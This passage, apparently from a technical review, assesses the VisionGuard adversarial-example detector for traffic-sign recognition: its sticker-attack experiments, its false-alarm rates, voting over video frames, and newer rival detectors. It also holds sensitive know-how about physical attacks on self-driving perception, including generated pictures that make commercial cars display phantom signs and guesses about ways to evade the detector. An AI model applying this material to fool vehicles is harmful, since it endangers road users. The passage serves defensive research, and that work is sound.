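The 16 seconds are also specific to large images and the group's hardware. On CIFAR-10 images, which have the same dimensions as the traffic-sign images in AdvNet, CW took 1.01 seconds and FGSM 0.0017 seconds. The group ran all its experiments on a general-purpose processor, and an attacker with better hardware would need less time.

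Physical attacks are the bigger problem. The threat model includes them because the attacker can prepare stickers in advance, so the time limit is no reason to assume that the attacker ignored the detector when designing them. The same applies to any digital attack on a stored image, such as a photograph uploaded to a website.

Kantaros and colleagues' second reason is that an attacker could hardly obtain complete information about both the network and its defence. This fits awkwardly with their assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. VisionGuard is a published method with few parts to discover, so an attacker who had reconstructed a car's neural network would probably not find the detector much harder to reconstruct. Keeping the transformation secret might still slow a less capable attacker.

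The Penn team has not reported a full test of VisionGuard against an attacker who knows about the detector, but results for a newer detector show how much such an attacker could weaken one. Yun and colleagues built a detector that combines the instability of the classifier's output with signals from its inner layers. It had an AUC of 96% or more against several standard attacks on CIFAR-10. They then tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. The classifier kept the right label or the detector raised an alarm for only 21% to 23% of the images.

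When Yun and colleagues paired the detector with a classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples, the figure rose to about 93%. The hardened classifier resists many attacks by itself, so the detector accounts for only part of that figure. Still, the result is a good reason to use a detector such as VisionGuard alongside a hardened classifier rather than in place of one.

### Where transformation-based detectors stand now

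Researchers are still working on the idea behind VisionGuard, usually as one part of a larger system. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on protecting vision sensors, describes detection through transformations as a growing body of work. It considers these detectors effective but criticizes most of them for using only a few measures of instability and not reasoning about what the image shows. The first criticism applies especially to VisionGuard, which uses one transformation and one score.

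In a survey of more than 500 papers on the safety of robots and other embodied systems, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, mention comparing predictions across transformations as one defence among many. Their table of defences for visual perception does not include the Penn detector. (Readers searching for later work should also know that Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, use the name VisionGuard for an unrelated method that cleans images with a diffusion model.)

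Newer detectors have much better reported results on CIFAR-10. At the FGSM strength where VisionGuard's AUC was 82.9%, Yun and colleagues report 99.85%. They used a deeper classifier, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Their detector takes more work to set up, since it needs extra trained modules with about one and a half times as many parameters as the classifier.

Some later detectors also compare an image with a compressed copy, but in more elaborate ways. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) uses JPEG2000, a relative of JPEG, and retrains a second copy of the classifier on compressed images. After a weak FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, the original network labelled 63% of the images correctly and the network for compressed images labelled 82% correctly, so the two often disagreed. The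 method sets its threshold from clean images alone, which avoids VisionGuard's dependence on known attacks, but the defender has to train and store another network.

The most developed recent version protects models that describe images in words. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten altered copies of each image using a mix of crops, masking, blur and JPEG compression. It measures how much the model's internal representation of the image changes, and sets the threshold so that about 95% of clean images pass. Images that fail go on to slower checks. The system caught more than 91% of attacked images in every setting and passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. For most clean images, it added about 0.1 seconds to a task that takes 1.8 seconds.

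Kadvil and colleagues use a mixture partly because an attacker can prepare for any single transformation. In one test, they scored each description by its similarity to a correct one. Against an attack designed to account for cropping, a defence that used only crops scored 0.359, almost the same as the 0.360 of a model with no defence. The full mixture scored 0.673, close to the 0.722 that the undefended model reached on clean images.

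## Does it work on stickered traffic signs and from a moving car?

VisionGuard catches most stickered traffic signs if it brightens the image instead of compressing it, and voting over several video frames usually makes it more accurate. It also raises many false alarms on clean signs. It made no errors in the one test with footage from a moving car, but that test used only 75 frames.

### The AdvNet photographs

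To test VisionGuard on stickers, Kantaros and colleagues built AdvNet, which they describe as the first dataset of clean and physically attacked traffic signs. They used the RP2 code to work out where to put black and white stickers on real stop, yield and "Speed Limit 35" signs. They then used a phone camera to photograph signs with and without stickers, varying the distance, angle, lighting and background. AdvNet contains 2,645 clean and 4,007 attacked photographs, all 32 × 32 pixels. Some of the stickered stop signs were made to fool GTSRB-CNN, and all the other stickered signs were made to fool LISA-CNN.

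| Classifier and sign | Clean photographs read correctly | Attacked photographs read correctly | Attacked photographs given the intended wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, stop | 78.1% | 36.0% | 3.7% |
| LISA-CNN, speed limit 35 | 72.5% | 18.5% | 48.6% |
| LISA-CNN, yield | 96.1% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GTSRB-CNN, stop | 82.2% | 21.3% | 0% |

The stickers cut LISA-CNN's overall accuracy from 82.7% to 31.6%, but on stop signs they rarely caused the intended error. LISA-CNN classified only 3.7% of the attacked stop sign photographs as the intended "Speed Limit 35" and 36.8% as "Speed Limit 55". GTSRB-CNN classified 44.7% of its attacked stop signs as pedestrian crossings. Kantaros and colleagues suggest that the background may affect the results, and they noticed that small changes in the stickers' size and position did too.

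Another team had no such trouble. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), it reports buying six American road signs and attacking LISA-CNN with the same method, using 90 combinations of sign and target label. LISA-CNN misread the sign in all 90 cases and gave the intended label in 95.6% of them. The team took every photograph from directly in front of the sign, which makes the attack easier than it is under AdvNet's varied conditions.

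A simpler reason for the 3.7% may be that Kantaros and colleagues counted only "Speed Limit 35" as a success. They placed the stop-sign stickers as in the original experiment, where the target was "Speed Limit 45". The other team's list of 16 of LISA-CNN's 17 labels includes speed limits of 25, 30, 35 and 45, but not 55. If "55" is a slip for 45, the stickers produced their original target label in more than a third of the photographs. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the pedestrian crossings.

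VisionGuard only checks whether the classifier's output is unstable, so it makes little difference which wrong label an attack produces. It matters more that LISA-CNN still classified almost a third of the attacked photographs correctly. VisionGuard may well miss many of these failed attacks, but missing them would do little harm.

### Brightening or compression?

The group tried 14 transformation settings on AdvNet. These are the AUCs for some of them, with KDE for comparison:

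| Detector | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard, strongest brightening (setting 200) | 89.43% | 97.81% |
| VisionGuard, mildest brightening (setting 90) | 79.95% | 93.93% |
| VisionGuard, rotation by 5 degrees | 78.18% | 90.76% |
| VisionGuard, JPEG at quality 92 | 66.37% | 86.21% |
| VisionGuard, most extreme zoom-out | 27.13% | 3.36% |
| KDE | 81.56% | not reported |

For both classifiers, the AUC rose with every increase in brightness. The strongest setting tried was 200, so a stronger one might have worked better. VisionGuard beat KDE with four of the 14 settings, all of which brightened the image. The group picked the best setting after seeing the results on these photographs, so VisionGuard's lead of about eight points is probably somewhat overstated.

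Zooming out gave the most surprising result, an AUC of 3.36%. This means that a clean sign almost always scored higher than an attacked one, so shrinking the picture changed the classifier's output more for clean signs. Attacked images are therefore less stable only under some transformations, and finding out which ones requires examples of attacks.

Brightening probably works because it fades the black stickers, as the group suggests, though it leaves the white ones in place. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* offers some indirect support. In its tests, turning the known sticker areas of the image white let LISA-CNN recover the correct label for 43% of the signs, while even very heavy JPEG compression, at quality 10, recovered only 13%. A recovered label isn't the same as a high VisionGuard score, but the order matches the AUCs. If fading is the reason,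 an attacker might do better with pale stickers, which AdvNet doesn't test separately.

The best transformation also depends on the kind of attack, since JPEG at quality 92 reached 95.0% on ImageNet but only 66.37% here. Brightening alone may be acceptable for a car, because stickers are a more realistic threat than altered pixel values.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose VisionGuard checks 100,000 photographs of signs for LISA-CNN, of which 100 show an attacked sign. At the threshold of 0.43, it flags 80% of attacked signs and 19% of clean ones, so it would raise 80 true alarms and about 19,000 false ones (0.19 × 99,900). Only about one alarm in 240 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

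The figures for GTSRB-CNN are better. At its threshold, VisionGuard flagged 95% of attacked signs and 4% of clean ones. That would give 95 true alarms and 3,996 false ones, so still only one alarm in 43 would be true.

LISA-CNN misread about 17% of the clean photographs, and a driver would want to know about those, so some of the false alarms might be useful. Kantaros and colleagues don't report how many of the false alarms were for misread signs. If they counted misread clean signs as positives, as they did in the digital tests, every false alarm was for a sign that LISA-CNN had read correctly.

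### The drive-by test

For a test with a moving car, the group used footage from the original sticker experiment. Eykholt and colleagues had mounted a phone on a car, driven down a straight track at 0 to 20 miles per hour, and filmed a stop sign from about 250 feet away until the car passed it. Taking every tenth frame gave 33 clean and 42 attacked images. Some of the attacked signs had stickers, and others had a printed poster with a subtler pattern covering the whole sign. LISA-CNN classified every clean frame correctly but only two of the attacked ones.

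With brightening, VisionGuard had an AUC of 100%. At the threshold chosen on AdvNet, it caught all 42 attacked frames and raised no false alarms.

VisionGuard raised no false alarms on the 33 clean frames, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the frames were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 8.7% at 95% confidence, which is almost five false alarms per second at 55 frames per second. And the frames weren't independent. Eykholt and colleagues recorded two consecutive videos of a clean stop sign, so the 33 frames probably come from just two approaches to the same sign.

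The test was also easy. VisionGuard scored 100% at all six brightness settings and KDE scored 99.63%, so the footage hardly distinguishes between them. JPEG compression still did poorly, with an AUC of 77.35%. At AdvNet's 19% false alarm rate, the chance of no false alarms in 33 independent clean frames would have been about one in a thousand. The footage was probably clearer than the AdvNet photographs, which would also explain why LISA-CNN made no mistakes on the clean frames.

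### Voting over several frames

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so a detector doesn't have to rely on a single frame. Kaur and colleagues use this in VisionGuard*, their 2023 extension. For each new frame, VisionGuard* looks back over a window of up to a set number of earlier frames that show the same sign, and raises an alarm if VisionGuard classified at least half the frames in the window as adversarial. The vote itself takes about 10 microseconds. Kaur and colleagues assume that a perfect tracking system has already matched the frames showing the same sign.

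They also prove a condition under which voting helps. Let p be the probability that VisionGuard judges one frame correctly, and let L be the number of past frames available. If p is above 0.5 and the frames err independently, the vote is more accurate than a single verdict whenever

L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of many independent results is far from its expected value. The vote can be wrong only if at most half of the L verdicts are correct, while the expected share is p. The inequality implies that this happens with probability at most 2 exp(−L(2p − 1)²/2). The condition follows from requiring this bound to be less than 1 − p, the error rate for a single frame, and solving for L.

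The two numerical examples in the paper are wrong. Kaur and colleagues give the minimum as 40.24 frames for p = 0.6 and 4.69 for p = 0.9. The formula gives 2 × 1.609/0.04 ≈ 80.5 and 2 × 2.996/0.64 ≈ 9.4, about twice the printed values. Kaur and colleagues probably left out the leading factor of 2.

The mistake matters little in practice, because the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With three independent frames and p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single frame.

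The independence assumption matters much more. Neighbouring frames show the same sign with the same stickers in nearly the same light, so if VisionGuard misclassifies one frame, it will probably misclassify the next. If it misclassified every frame, voting would not improve the result.

Kaur and colleagues tested VisionGuard* on new videos of clean and stickered signs. The videos lasted about 12 seconds each, and the phone camera started around 15 metres from the sign and moved closer. VisionGuard used the thresholds chosen on AdvNet. The table gives the percentage of frames that it judged correctly, averaged over the videos:

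| Classifier and sign | Single frame | Vote, T = 30 | Vote, all past frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| LISA-CNN, clean speed limit 35 | 85.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked speed limit 35 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked yield | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
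| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 85.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN, attacked stop | 77.2% | 88.7% | 97.2% |

Voting helped in almost every case, though VisionGuard* still gave a false alarm on 7% of the frames showing clean stop signs. The single-frame results on attacked stop signs are much better than the AdvNet results would suggest. One reason may be that the stickers fooled LISA-CNN more often in the videos, where it read only 1.6% of the attacked stop-sign frames correctly, compared with 36.0% in AdvNet.

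The attacked yield signs show that the errors weren't independent. If they had been, a detector that was right on 86.3% of single frames would have been right more than 99.9% of the time after a vote over 30 frames. The actual figure was 90.2%, and using all past frames lowered it to 83.3%.

That last number is five sixths, the average you would get from six videos if the vote were wrong throughout just one of them. Kaur and colleagues mention only five videos per sign, so this may be a coincidence. A long run of early mistakes can outvote correct verdicts from closer to the sign. Kaur and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the later frames, which seems sensible, but they did not test it.

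### Rival detectors and adversarial patches

Kaur and colleagues added the same voting step to the entropy-based detector and to the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the classifier's internal values for an image are from its values for the training images.

On LISA-CNN, VisionGuard* was the most accurate on average. The entropy detector did well on stop signs but very badly on speed-limit signs, where it recognised only 34% of the attacked frames one at a time and 11.2% when voting over all past frames. Voting makes a detector worse if it is usually wrong, which is why the proposition requires p to be above 0.5. The Mahalanobis detector caught only about a third of the frames of attacked yield signs. Its threshold put it at a disadvantage on attacked signs generally, because Kaur and colleagues had limited false alarms by choosing a threshold that caught only half of the attacks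 in AdvNet.

On GTSRB-CNN, the entropy detector matched or beat VisionGuard at every window length, for both clean and attacked stop signs. With single frames, it was right on 91.2% of clean and 86.0% of attacked frames, compared with 85.8% and 77.2% for VisionGuard. Kaur and colleagues conclude that VisionGuard* performs more consistently across signs and classifiers. That is a fair reading of the results, but the entropy detector would be the better choice for protecting only GTSRB-CNN's classification of stop signs.

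They also tested single images with an adversarial patch, which sits beside an object instead of covering part of it. The patch was meant to make ResNet-50 label any ImageNet photograph as "toaster". VisionGuard's AUC was 93.5% with strong brightening, compared with 84.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. With a slightly weaker brightness setting and a threshold of 3.6, VisionGuard caught 90% of the patched images and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the clean ones. The entropy detector caught 97% but wrongly flagged 32.5%.

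With strong brightening, the AUC on three other classifiers ranged from 84.9% for Inception v3 to 96.4% for VGG16. These results suggest that brightening can help detect attacks other than black stickers. However, Kaur and colleagues pasted the patches into the images digitally, so the test doesn't cover the effects of printing and photographing a patch.

### Do these attacks work on cars that people can buy?

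LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are small research classifiers, and an attack that fools them may not fool a commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing academic attacks can be highly reliable against certain functions of commercial sign-reading systems, but that they don't generalise well and their overall success rate is much lower.

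One likely reason is "spatial memorization", in which a car that has recognised a sign remembers it for that location. An attack meant to hide the sign therefore has to keep working throughout the approach. Even so, an attacker who knows which systems are vulnerable could target those.

A newer kind of attack has been far more successful. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to a person but that a car mistakes for traffic signs. They drove two commercial vehicles past the pictures ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing". The car's memory helps the attacker here, because a false sign may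 need to fool the system only briefly.

VisionGuard might not detect these pictures. They have no real sign underneath for the classifier to recognise once the image is brightened, and LISA-CNN would have to label them as some sign anyway. The pictures also seem to keep working when the light changes. In road tests on a research model, Ma and colleagues found that their false speed-limit sign worked 97.7% of the time in sunshine, 98.8% under cloud and 96.6% at night. If brightening the image changes the classifier's output as little as those changes in light did, VisionGuard's score would stay low and it would raise no alarm.
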